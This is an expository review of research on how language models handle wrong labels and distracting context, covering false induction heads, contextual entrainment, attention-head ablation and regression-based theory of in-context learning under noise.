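A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a small network called an MLP. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, using weights that determine how much it takes from each. The MLP then processes each token's numbers separately. Both add their output to the existing numbers:

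numbers after the layer = numbers before it + output of the heads + output of the MLP

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's numbers into logits, one score for each possible next token. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model used in several of these experiments, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total.

Because each layer adds to the same list of numbers, researchers can convert the numbers at an earlier layer into logits and see which answer has the highest logit at that point. They can also switch off an attention head by setting its output to zero.

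### Induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text. If token B came after token A, and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises its logit. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the nonsense sequence "Category 40 ids node struction". When "Category 40 ids node" appears again, "struction" becomes the most probable next token. The model is unlikely to have learned this sequence in pretraining, so it must be copying it from the prompt. The paper credits the finding to Elhage and colleagues (2021) and Olsson and colleagues (2022).

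In a prompt of labelled film reviews, every label follows the word "Sentiment:", so matching that word alone does not favour one label over the other. To copy the right label, an attention head must also give more weight to reviews that resemble the new one. This helps the model when the labels on those reviews are correct and hurts it when they are wrong.

### The layer at which wrong labels take effect

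Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for the point at which wrong labels change the answer. They tested 11 models on 14 text classification datasets, with up to 40 demonstrations per prompt. The labels were either all correct or all wrong, and the wrong ones were consistent, so if one vegetable was labelled "sport", so was every other vegetable in the prompt.

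With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with wrong labels than with correct ones, 15 points lower with random labels, and 12 points lower when half the labels were wrong. GPT-J followed the wrong labels rather than simply being confused by them. On datasets with more than two labels, the rate at which it chose the specific wrong label implied by the demonstrations doubled as the number of demonstrations rose to 40.

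Halawi and colleagues then read out an answer at every layer. In GPT-J's early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the labels were correct or wrong. On all but two datasets, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14. After that, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels and fall with wrong ones. The other models showed the same pattern, but the split came at different layers.

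The researchers call this "overthinking" because the model would have been more accurate if it had stopped at an earlier layer. To measure the gain from stopping early, they switched off everything after a chosen layer (layer 16 for GPT-J). The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, stopped early | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, stopped early |
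|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Stopping early recovered 10 of the 28 points GPT-J had lost, but lowered its score with correct labels by 1.5 points. The other two models gained much less. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so GPT-NeoX's gain of 0.9 could be due to chance.

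Most of the harm in GPT-J came from the attention heads. Switching off only the heads after layer 16 raised accuracy to 47.6%, almost as much as removing those layers altogether. Switching off only the MLPs raised it to 38.0%.

The middle layers appear to use stored knowledge of what the labels mean. In a film review task, Halawi and colleagues found that stopping the model's computation early gave better accuracy than guessing when the labels were "positive" and "negative", but not when the researchers replaced those words with "A" and "B" and made the labels inconsistent with the original key.

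### Heads that copy false labels

Halawi and colleagues next searched for the heads responsible. They used a toy task with labels such as "animal" and "sport", and gave each head a score based on where it directed its attention when the model was about to label a new word:

score = attention to the labels of words in the same class − attention to all other labels / (number of possible labels − 1)

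Suppose the new word is "beet" and the prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport". An attention head scores highly if it attends to those three labels and ignores the labels of animals and games. The researchers plotted these scores for three models. In all three, the scores were low in the early layers and rose around the layers where accuracy diverged.

Switching off the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong ones by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets. Accuracy with correct labels hardly changed, and switching off five random heads barely narrowed the gap. The five heads also raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's, while random heads produced almost no difference. Halawi and colleagues call them false induction heads because they continue a pattern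 from the prompt, but match inputs by class instead of by exact token.

This is good evidence that these heads cause part of the problem, since the researchers found them on the toy task and the effect also appeared on real datasets. But most of the gap remained. When only half the labels were wrong, which is closer to an ordinary noisy prompt, switching off the heads narrowed the gap by only 15% on average, and widened it by 20% on one dataset of sentence pairs.

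### Contextual entrainment

Text in the prompt can affect the answer even if it contains no labels or full sentences. Niu and colleagues found that a token becomes more probable merely because it appeared earlier in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. They tested GPT2-XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion weights on 15 kinds of factual question, each preceded by a short context. The table shows average probabilities for Llama 3.1 8B, with examples of contexts that would precede "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are".

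| Context | Example | Distractor token, without → with context | Correct token, without → with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | 0.48% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Single random token | Promotion | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

Niu and colleagues report that distractor tokens could become 10 to 100 times more probable. The averages for all five models fell within this range when the context was irrelevant or random. With a related context, the increase was only about four- to sevenfold, but the distractor was more probable to begin with.

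They also tested counterfactual contexts, which contain a false statement. "On the inside, bananas are green" made "green" more probable than a true statement about bananas would make "white". The question was still about mangoes, so the false statement did not contradict the answer.

In one example, Llama 3.1 8B confidently completes "Greece is located on the continent of" with "Europe" when given no other context. If "Japan is in Asia" comes before the prompt, "Asia" becomes much more probable, although the added sentence is true and gives no information about Greece. Adding only the word "Asia" also has this effect.

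Average logits for questions about which continent a landmark is on show how the change works. Because of the softmax function, one token's probability divided by another's equals e raised to the difference between their logits. Without context, the correct continent had a logit of 17.59 and the distractor 11.90, so the correct one was about 300 times as probable:

e^(17.59 − 11.90) ≈ 296

With a related context, the logits were 17.46 and 15.64:

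e^(17.46 − 15.64) ≈ 6

The correct continent's logit hardly changed, but its lead over the distractor shrank from about 300 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

### Why this is not induction, and why related text can help

An induction head raises the logit of B when A, the token that preceded B earlier in the prompt, appears again. Entrainment, by contrast, raises the probability of even a single random token at the start of the prompt, which has no token before it that could reappear. Niu and colleagues also point out that the strength of entrainment depends on the meaning of the context, and that induction largely does not depend on it.

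The random-token test is the clearest evidence for the distinction. The prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" does repeat much of its wording, so induction could contribute to the rise in Tokyo's probability. A prompt full of demonstrations in the same layout also repeats its wording, so both mechanisms may be at work there.

Related contexts often made the correct answer more probable too, probably because they clarified the task. Llama 3.1 8B's most probable continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". After the sentence "In Russia, the primary language is Russian", "Spanish" became the most probable continuation. Across questions about countries' languages, the average probability of the right answer rose from 23% to 56%. Much like a demonstration, the sentence about Russia identified the task but also made its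 own answer, "Russian", more probable.

For questions about landmarks and continents, where the wording already makes the task clear, a related context lowered the right answer's average probability from 36% to 28%. The benefit of a related context therefore depends on how unclear the task is from the question alone.

### Switching off the entrainment heads

To find the heads involved, Niu and colleagues gave each of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads an adjustable switch. They trained the switches to raise the correct answer's logit relative to the distractor's while turning off as few heads as possible. This turned off about 3% to 10% of the heads, depending on the kind of question.

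One prompt stated that the capital of Germany was Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. Berlin and Moscow were the second and fourth most probable answers, but fell to 53rd and 68th with 36 attention heads switched off. Berlin did not appear in the prompt, so these heads must do more than copy tokens from it, and they also seem to affect the probability of words the model associates with the context.

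Across the test questions on capital cities, a distracting context reduced the right answer's lead over the distractor from 10.8 to 7.7 logits. Switching off the heads raised the lead to 13.2, higher than it was without a distracting context.

The search found somewhat different heads each time. In five repeat runs, the heads shared by any two runs made up 32% to 55% of all the heads found in either, compared with 3% to 5% expected by chance. The overlap is more than chance would explain, but several different sets of heads can apparently serve the same function. The model may also have backup components that take over when others are turned off.

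### Are the same heads responsible for every kind of question?

Niu and colleagues found a different set of entrainment heads for each kind of question and concluded that the heads are specific to a task. Their results also show some overlap. The heads found for questions about capital cities worked nearly as well on questions about continents as the heads found for continents did, but much less well on questions about which company made a product.

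Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this directly. They used 19 kinds of relation, such as a country's capital, an object's colour or the whole that a part belongs to. For each one, they selected 80 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and they selected another 80 using a mixture of all the relations. They measured how much of the damage each set repaired:

recovery = gain in the right answer's lead after switching off the heads / loss of lead caused by the distractor

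If a distractor cuts the lead from 8 to 5 and switching off the heads raises it to 9.4, the recovery is 4.4 / 3, or about 1.47. A value above 1 means the right answer leads by more than it did without the distractor.

The heads found with the mixture had an average recovery of 1.46, slightly better than the 1.40 for heads found on the relation being tested. On average, the mixed set shared 33 of its 80 heads with the set for a single relation, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Heads found on one relation still worked best on that relation and worst on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi conclude that the relations share a core set of heads and that additional heads matter for particular relations. They report similar results for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

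The recovery experiments used only the 76% of test prompts where the model favoured the right answer without the distractor and the distractor clearly reduced that answer's lead. The results therefore describe how to repair the damage, but not how often it occurs.

### Whole sentences

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the idea of contextual entrainment from single tokens to sentences. In one prompt, the statement "Paris is part of France" comes before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" For each of 26 models, Liu and Chu measured how probable the same statement was as a reply, with and without the context, and averaged the change over the statement's tokens.

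In the six models used for the head experiments, log-probability rose by an average of 2.02 per token, equivalent to making each token about 7.5 times as probable. The effect also occurred with opinions and with false statements such as "Tokyo is part of France".

Liu and Chu also found shared heads. They trained switches separately for 16 kinds of question and selected the heads that were turned off for at least eight of them, 2% to 4% of all heads. Switching these off cut the average increase from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 2.01. Two studies using different methods therefore support the view that much of the effect passes through shared heads.

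### Larger models and the size of the boost

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured token-level entrainment in two older families of models, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. They found that the increase in the distractor's logit roughly follows a power law:

increase = *a* × *N*^*b*

Here *N* is the number of weights, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. For counterfactual contexts in Cerebras-GPT, *b* was −0.33, so a model ten times larger had about half the increase. For random tokens, *b* was +0.22, so a model ten times larger had about 1.6 times the increase.

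Unlike those of Niu and colleagues, their counterfactual contexts directly contradict the correct answer. For example, the context states that the capital of Germany is Munich, and the question asks for Germany's capital.

The table shows average logits for the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models. A negative lead means that the distractor was ahead.

| Context | Distractor's increase, 111 million weights | Distractor's increase, 13 billion weights | Right answer's lead with context, 111 million | Right answer's lead with context, 13 billion |
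|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.7 | 2.3 | −5.5 | 1.0 |
| Related | 7.1 | 3.9 | −4.1 | 4.4 |
| Irrelevant | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Random token | 0.8 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 8.2 |

Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at ignoring false claims but worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens. "Worse" here refers to how much the tokens shift the logits, not to how many errors the model makes. Random tokens in the prompt reduced the right answer's lead by more logits in the large model, but the lead was still larger than in the small model because the large model's stored knowledge was stronger.

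They suggest that larger models get better both at reproducing patterns from the prompt and at filtering out content that conflicts with stored knowledge, but that the filter works only on meaningful text. This would explain the opposite trends, but they did not examine any attention heads to check it.

Liu and Chu tested newer models with up to 72 billion parameters. The probability of repeating a true statement rose less in larger models, as with the related contexts in Cerebras-GPT, but the effect for false statements grew slightly with size. The two studies may disagree about false statements because Kukreja and colleagues measured only the false answer, while Liu and Chu averaged over the whole sentence. In "Tokyo is part of France", only the last word makes the sentence false, so the average mostly measures the repetition of harmless words.

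### From a higher probability to a wrong answer

A token whose probability rises a hundredfold, from 0.0035% to 0.35%, is still very improbable. If the software always picks the most probable token, entrainment changes the answer only when the distractor overtakes every other token. On the capital-city questions that Niu and colleagues used, the distracting context raised the distractor's average rank from about 1,757 to 38, but the correct token's average rank stayed at 1.00, so the answer stayed the same.

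Other tests did find more wrong answers. Liu and Chu let six models write their own replies to factual questions and checked them against the answer key. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the models.

| Model | No context | True statement about something else | False statement about the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
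| Mistral 7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

The base models, which have had no instruction tuning, lost the most points. They may have lost some of them by continuing the text without answering the question. True but irrelevant statements affected the instruction-tuned models much less, but these models still lost 16 to 24 points when the prompt contained a false answer.

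If entrainment caused these errors, removing it should restore accuracy. Liu and Chu tested this using true statements as context. The table shows the results averaged across the six models.

| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without context (%) | Accuracy with context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5 | 60.7 |
| Random | 2.01 | 73.4 | 58.8 |
| Found for each kind of question | 0.05 | 70.7 | 62.1 |
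| Shared | 1.11 | 75.2 | 64.5 |

Switching off the heads found for each kind of question almost eliminated entrainment, but recovered only 1.4 of the nearly 17 points of accuracy lost with the context. Either entrainment was not the main cause of the errors, or switching off the heads did enough other damage to hide the benefit. It did do some damage, because accuracy without any context fell by 6.8 points. Switching off the shared heads removed less entrainment but recovered more accuracy, 3.8 points.

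This also shows why a narrower gap between noisy and clean prompts is not enough to judge an intervention. Switching off the heads for each kind of question cut the gap between accuracy with and without context from 16.8 points to 8.6, but mostly by lowering accuracy on clean prompts. Halawi and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting accuracy with correct labels, which hardly fell.

Setting a head's output to zero can itself cause errors. If the output is normally far from zero, the later layers receive inputs unlike any from training. Halawi and colleagues suggest using the head's average output instead. Zheng and Shi replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt without the distractor, and report that the effect of the shared heads did not depend on setting their outputs to zero.

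The heads may also help the model answer correctly. When Niu and colleagues switched off the heads found for capital cities, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 54.5% on questions about which country a landmark is in, but rose from 37.0% to 60.3% on questions about languages. They consider this measure unreliable because some questions, such as what colour an apple is, have several valid answers. That objection is weaker for landmarks, which are normally in one country. On spelling and translation tasks with a few demonstrations, accuracy fell by at most a few points.

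Those tasks require some use of the prompt, but a system that answers questions from retrieved documents relies on it much more. It often has to copy a name or number the model has never encountered. Zheng and Shi leave tests of such systems to future work, so it is unknown whether switching off the shared heads would stop harmful copying while preserving the copying these systems need.

Entrainment does not readily explain every kind of distraction either. It fits when the model gives the wrong city because that city was in the prompt, but it fits less well with Shi and colleagues' soap problem, where the model ignored the irrelevant number but still miscounted the bars.

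The experiments that switched off individually selected attention heads used small models, with at most 9 billion weights, and most of the questions had short factual answers. Liu and Chu turned off extended reasoning in the Qwen3 models that offer it. A model that writes out its reasoning has more chances to reject a distractor, but each mention of the distractor adds another copy to the text.

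## How much a model should trust its examples: a calculation

Copying labels from similar demonstrations helps only if the labels are right, so a model should rely less on its demonstrations when their labels are more likely to be wrong. The two calculations below use invented numbers to illustrate how much this matters. They do not describe what a language model computes.

### One exception among eight demonstrations

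Suppose a prompt contains eight labelled film reviews. Seven have the expected label. The eighth praises a film and mentions the year 1987, but is labelled "negative". Under the ordinary rule, praise is positive and complaint is negative, so the eighth label is a mistake. Under an odd rule, reviews that mention a year get the opposite label. None of the other seven mentions a year, so the odd rule fits all eight. Such rules are rare, so a reader initially gives the ordinary rule a probability of 0.999 and the odd one 0.001.

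Let *e* be the probability that any one label is wrong, independently of the others. The ordinary rule needs seven correct labels and one error, which has a probability of (1 − *e*)⁷ × *e*. The odd rule needs eight correct labels, with a probability of (1 − *e*)⁸. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio of the two gives

odds for the ordinary rule = 999 × *e* / (1 − *e*)

The odds are about 111 to 1 in favour of the ordinary rule if one label in ten is wrong, and about 10 to 1 against it if one label in 10,000 is wrong. They are even when one label in 1,000 is wrong (*e* = 0.001), because a labelling mistake is then as likely as the odd rule.

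The reader does badly whether it assumes too few wrong labels or too many. If a tenth of labels are wrong and it assumes almost none are, it picks the wrong rule in about 99% of prompts like this one. If almost none are wrong and it assumes a tenth are, it picks the wrong rule in about 91%.

A reader who expects errors can still learn an unusual rule, but needs more evidence. With *e* = 0.1, each exception that fits the unusual rule divides the odds in favour of the ordinary rule by nine. After three exceptions, the odds are 1.4 to 1 in favour of the ordinary rule, and after four they are about 7 to 1 against it. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If one annotator misunderstood the instructions, all four exceptions might come from a single mistake.

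### One noisy number

Theoretical work on in-context learning often uses linear regression, because researchers can calculate the best possible answer and compare a model with it. Each demonstration pairs an input *x* with an output *y*:

*y* = *wx* + noise

Each prompt has its own fixed weight *w*, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate *w* from the demonstrations and predict *y* for a new *x*.

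Least squares picks the *w* with the smallest total squared error on the demonstrations. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights, λ*w*², to that total. With a single weight, the solution is

estimated *w* = sum of *xy* / (sum of *x*² + λ)

Setting λ to 0 gives least squares. The best λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of *w*. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) applies this standard result to prompts of this kind. Here the best λ is 1 if the noise has variance 1, and 0 if there is no noise.

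Suppose the true *w* is 1 and the prompt has one demonstration, at *x* = 0.5. Its output would be 0.5 without noise, but noise of +1 raises it to 1.5. The model has to predict the output at *x* = 2, where the right answer is 2.

| Demonstration | Method | Estimated *w* | Prediction at *x* = 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* = 1.5 (noisy) | Least squares | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| *y* = 1.5 (noisy) | Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
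| *y* = 0.5 (no noise) | Least squares | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *y* = 0.5 (no noise) | Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

In both cases, the ridge estimate is a fifth of the least-squares one. Shrinking the estimate this much removes most of the error caused by an exaggerated label, but it makes the estimate far too small when the label is accurate.

A single case could be luck, so the next table shows the squared error at *x* = 2, averaged over all possible weights and noise. It also includes an equivalent of the zero-shot baseline, a method that ignores the demonstration and always predicts 0, the average output.

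| Method | Noise of variance 1 | No noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the demonstration | 4 | 4 |
| Least squares | 16 | 0 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 3.2 | 2.56 |

With noise, least squares does four times as badly as ignoring the demonstration. Ridge regression gets some benefit from the demonstration in both columns but, unlike least squares, doesn't get a perfect score when there is no noise.

Even the best method has an error of 3.2 in the noisy column, because one noisy demonstration cannot determine *w* exactly. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, a theoretical paper, divides a model's error into the uncertainty inherent in the task and the model's distance from the best predictor. Least squares has an error of 16, of which 3.2 is unavoidable and 12.8 comes from trusting the demonstration too much.

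The choice between least squares and ridge regression matters less as demonstrations accumulate. With 20 noisy demonstrations at *x* = 0.5, their average squared errors are 0.8 and 0.67.

### How training sets the penalty

A network can learn the penalty from its training prompts. Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on regression prompts with 40 demonstrations and eight weights to estimate. When the training prompts had no noise, the transformers' predictions closely matched those of least squares. When the researchers added noise, the predictions most closely matched those of ridge regression with the best penalty for that noise level, and the penalty increased with the noise.

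Network size also mattered. When the training data contained no noise, networks with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression, and only those with eight or more behaved like least squares. A small model can therefore behave as if it had been trained on noisy examples even when it was not, which is a reason to read the earlier results on small language models and reversed labels with care.

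Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers as Statisticians* that larger transformers can carry out least squares or ridge regression with close to the lowest possible error, given the right weights. Whether training finds those weights depends on the prompts it uses.

### Clean training, noisy prompts

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style network on noiseless prompts with 20 weights to estimate. They then added six kinds of noise to the demonstrations' labels and estimated how much the network could tolerate. In the table, σ sets the size of the noise. For Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, σ is the standard deviation.

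| Kind of noise | Estimated threshold σ |
|---|---|
| Uniform (any value in a range is equally likely) | 1.10 |
| Gaussian | 0.45 |
| Poisson | 0.43 |
| Exponential | 0.39 |
| Multiplicative (in proportion to the label) | 0.23 |
| Salt and pepper (some labels jump up or down) | 0.22 |

Outputs in this task have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the Gaussian threshold is about a tenth of a typical output. The thresholds are rough, because the paper describes them in three different ways, as the point where the error passes a fixed limit, where the network stops beating simpler methods, and where its performance is no longer comparable with the noiseless case. The high threshold for uniform noise is also puzzling, because the average error of least squares depends only on the variance of the noise. Least squares would therefore have about the same threshold for uniform and Gaussian noise.

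Cheng and colleagues found that when the prompt contained about 20 demonstrations, the error of least squares rose sharply while the network's accuracy kept improving, so clean training had not simply taught the network least squares. Least squares does badly there because 20 demonstrations are just enough to fit 20 weights exactly, including the noise. The inputs usually vary very little in some direction, so the method divides by a small number and magnifies the noise, as it did at *x* = 0.5.

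In an earlier experiment, reported in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) also tested a clean-trained network on noisy prompts with 20 weights. The network closely tracked least squares except near 20 demonstrations, but its error also had a bump. The two papers' results differ on the bump, but both show the network departing from least squares in the same place.

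One possible reason is that the network computes least squares only approximately. On noiseless prompts with 20 demonstrations, where least squares makes no error, Garg and colleagues measured an error of 0.02 for the network, on a scale where always predicting 0 scores 1. An approximation that never divides by very small numbers would act like a slight penalty. Neither paper tests this explanation.

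Beating least squares on noisy prompts is also a modest achievement. Cheng and colleagues call least squares the best possible estimator, but that is true only without noise. Ridge regression with the right penalty would have been a harder baseline to beat. Garg and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect a network trained on noiseless data to learn that penalty.

### Training with noise

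Cheng and colleagues then trained networks of three sizes on labels with noise of standard deviation 0.2 to 1, and compared them with networks trained on clean labels. They report the results in graphs and text but don't give exact numbers. For the 12-layer network, training noise made little difference when the noise in the test prompts was below 0.5. Above that, networks trained with substantial noise did significantly better than those trained with little or none. The two smaller sizes improved less.

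Training with heavy noise noticeably lowered the smallest, three-layer network's accuracy on prompts with little or no noise. The two larger networks did about as well on those prompts as their versions trained on clean data.

A network large enough to compute ridge regression accurately would lose very little accuracy on clean prompts with many demonstrations. With *n* demonstrations and far fewer weights, the ridge estimate is roughly *n* / (*n* + λ) times the least-squares one, so with 100 demonstrations and λ = 1, the penalty shrinks the estimate by only about 1%. Ridge regression lost more accuracy on the noiseless demonstration in the second calculation because that prompt had only one demonstration and the calculation assumed noise as large as a typical weight. The smallest network may have lost more accuracy on clean prompts because it had too few layers to handle both cases.

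### Estimating the noise from the prompt

Nobody has to choose one penalty for every prompt if the demonstrations themselves reveal how noisy they are. A single demonstration cannot do this, because some weight always fits it exactly. Two can. Suppose a prompt has two demonstrations at *x* = 0.5, with outputs of 1.5 and 0.5. They disagree, and the usual estimate of the noise variance from that disagreement is 0.5. Ridge regression with λ = 0.5 then gives

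estimated *w* = (0.75 + 0.25) / (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5) = 1

and predicts 2 at *x* = 2. If both outputs had been 0.5, the estimated noise would have been 0, the method would have become least squares, and the prediction would again have been 2. Landing exactly on the right answer in the noisy case is luck, but the method needed no prior knowledge of the noise.

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks can learn to make this adjustment. The researchers used linear transformers, which have no MLPs and no softmax in their attention. Each prompt had 20 demonstrations and ten weights to estimate, and the amount of noise varied between prompts. Networks with two layers behaved as if every prompt had the same moderate amount of noise. With three or more layers, they improved quickly across the whole range of noise levels,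 and with five or more they matched or beat a noise-estimating version of ridge regression that the researchers had tuned for the task.

Deeper networks did not always gain this ability. A more restricted design, which can't rescale its output according to the noise, behaved as if all prompts had roughly the same noise level. When the training prompts had only two noise levels, the most flexible design had lower error than a simpler one on those two levels but higher error on levels absent from training. Mixed training therefore avoids much of the trade-off between clean and noisy prompts, but possibly only within the range of noise it covers.

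Theory supports training on tasks of mixed difficulty. Ma and Wang (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove that a transformer pretrained this way can adapt to the difficulty of a new task. It learns easy tasks faster and tolerates changes in the mix of tasks at test time, up to a set limit.

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) examines the same trade-off when the tasks themselves change, for example when their weights no longer centre on 0. A higher penalty makes the prediction less sensitive to the change but may reduce accuracy when there is no change. For one-layer linear transformers, the paper derives an error bound in which the tolerable change grows with the square root of the model's capacity, so four times the capacity allows twice the change. Simulations came close to this. Tests on 21 language models with up to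 7 billion parameters gave only qualitative support, and a model had to be capable of in-context learning before it could be robust at all. The bound does not cover mislabelled demonstrations, where larger language models followed reversed labels more readily than small ones.

### A few bad examples instead of noise everywhere

Ridge regression makes the same correction whether every label is slightly wrong or a few are badly wrong. In the second case, it would be better to identify and ignore the bad demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues tested their clean-trained network with one to 16 outliers per prompt. The network generally did better than least squares and the other simple methods, especially when the outliers were large, but these methods do not try to detect outliers.

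In *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) analyse what a network can learn to ignore. In their model of a classification task, every input contains a relevant pattern, which determines its label, and an irrelevant one. Some demonstrations also contain an outlier pattern and have unreliable labels. Their example is a collection of reviews in which an attacker has labelled every review containing "James Bond" as positive. During training, the demonstrations with outliers have random labels, so the network can reduce its error by ignoring those demonstrations.

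They compare a linear transformer with Mamba, a type of network that reads a sequence in order and keeps a running summary. In its simplest form, a linear transformer adds up votes:

score = sum over demonstrations of (label × similarity to the question)

where the label is +1 or −1. Mamba multiplies each vote by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. Training drives the gate close to 0 for demonstrations with an outlier. The gate also falls with distance from the question, so the nearest clean demonstrations count most.

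For the one-layer linear transformer, the guarantee holds only if fewer than half the demonstrations have outliers. This is the same limit as in the earlier calculation with reversed labels. For Mamba, the limit depends on training:

share of outliers in the test prompt < share in training × training prompt length / test prompt length

The guarantee requires the test prompt to contain fewer outliers than the average training prompt. Training on prompts of 20 demonstrations with 60% outliers means 12 per prompt, so the guarantee covers up to 11 in a new prompt. If the training prompts had no outliers, it covers none. Networks trained on clean prompts may still handle outliers, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In simulations that trained on 20 demonstrations with 60% outliers, Mamba's error stayed below 1% even when almost 80% of the test demonstrations had outliers. The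 linear transformer's error was large when more than 50% had them.

Outliers also slow training. The number of steps required is proportional to 1 / (1 − share of outliers), so training with 60% outliers takes about 2.5 times as many steps as training without them.

The difference was much smaller on real film reviews. Li and colleagues trained three-layer versions of both networks on prompts with eight demonstrations, a quarter of which contained "James Bond", and tested them on prompts in which three quarters did. With these outliers in random positions, Mamba scored 73.9% and the linear transformer 70.0%. When the outliers were nearest the question, Mamba's score fell to 72.0%, because its gate gives distant clean demonstrations little weight. Neither guarantee covers this test, yet the linear transformer stayed well above chance. The comparison has no score for prompts without outliers,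 so it does not show how much the outliers reduced accuracy.

### What does not carry over to language

Li and colleagues' guarantees hold only if each new outlier is a combination of outliers from training and the question contains no outliers. A network that has learned to ignore "James Bond" is therefore not guaranteed to ignore a sentence about cinema seats. The analysis also assumes that patterns do not overlap, but a word such as "superb" can be relevant in one review and misleading in another. Li and colleagues list this assumption and the single-layer network as limitations.

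Regression prompts also have a fixed layout that shows where each demonstration begins and which number is its label. Tong and colleagues observe that theories of this type assume a standard format and demonstrations from one coherent source. These theories have no counterpart to an off-task demonstration or a stray remark in a document. Wrong answers in text also differ from right ones in kind rather than by a small amount, as when "Earth" is given as the smallest unit of living things.

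Errors in text are also often related. In the regression prompts, each label has its own error, so the noise averages out over many demonstrations, but documents retrieved for the same question may share a mistake. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) treats retrieved texts as noisy demonstrations whose noise depends on the question. Its analysis, also of linear regression, suggests that such a system has a limit on how well it can generalise that ordinary in-context learning does not have.

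The networks in these experiments learned one kind of task from prompts with a known amount of noise. A language model learns from text with many kinds of errors, and its developers do not set the error rate it allows for. Later training on clean data may lower that rate, but this is a separate claim that is hard to check from the model's answers alone.

The first calculation shows why. With starting odds of 999 to 1 and an error rate of 10%, a reader keeps the ordinary rule after three exceptions and abandons it after four. Starting odds of 9 to 1 and an error rate of one third produce the same switch:

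9 × (1/2)³ ≈ 1.1, and 9 × (1/2)⁴ ≈ 0.6

A few wrong labels might therefore have little effect on a language model's predictions either because the model assigns some probability to errors in its demonstrations or because it has strong stored knowledge of the ordinary rule. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by repeating the test with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". If a lone exception among otherwise consistent labels still had little effect, stored knowledge of what the labels mean could not be the reason.

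## The argument that clean training data leaves models unprepared

Ridge regression copes with noisy demonstrations because it allows for error, and small networks learned to make that allowance when their training prompts contained noise. The argument that clean training data leaves language models unprepared has the same form. It rests on three premises:

1. The prompts that developers curate for training contain little irrelevant or false context.
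2. A model learns to rely on its context as far as training rewards it for doing so.
3. Prompts in real use contain noise.

The conclusion is that the model will rely too much on noisy context. All three premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not strictly follow from them, and the evidence for it depends on how "clean" is defined.

### Three meanings of "clean"

"Clean" can refer to the answer a model learns to give, the material given with the question, or the wording and layout. The table shows a training example about the capital of Peru with one of these changed at a time.

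| Property | Clean | Not clean |
|---|---|---|
| Correct target | The answer to learn is "Lima". | The answer to learn is "Cusco". |
| Relevant context | The passage names Lima as the capital. | The passage describes Peru's potato harvest. |
| Uniform format | Every question and answer in the dataset has the same wording. | The wording varies from one example to the next. |

The target is the answer that training makes more likely. A target is clean if it is correct, whatever the prompt contains, and a context is clean if everything in it is relevant and correct. A developer can pair a noisy context with a clean target, such as the passage about potatoes with the answer "Lima". The model then has to ignore the passage and use its stored knowledge.

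The argument concerns clean contexts and uniform formats. It gives no reason to train on wrong answers.

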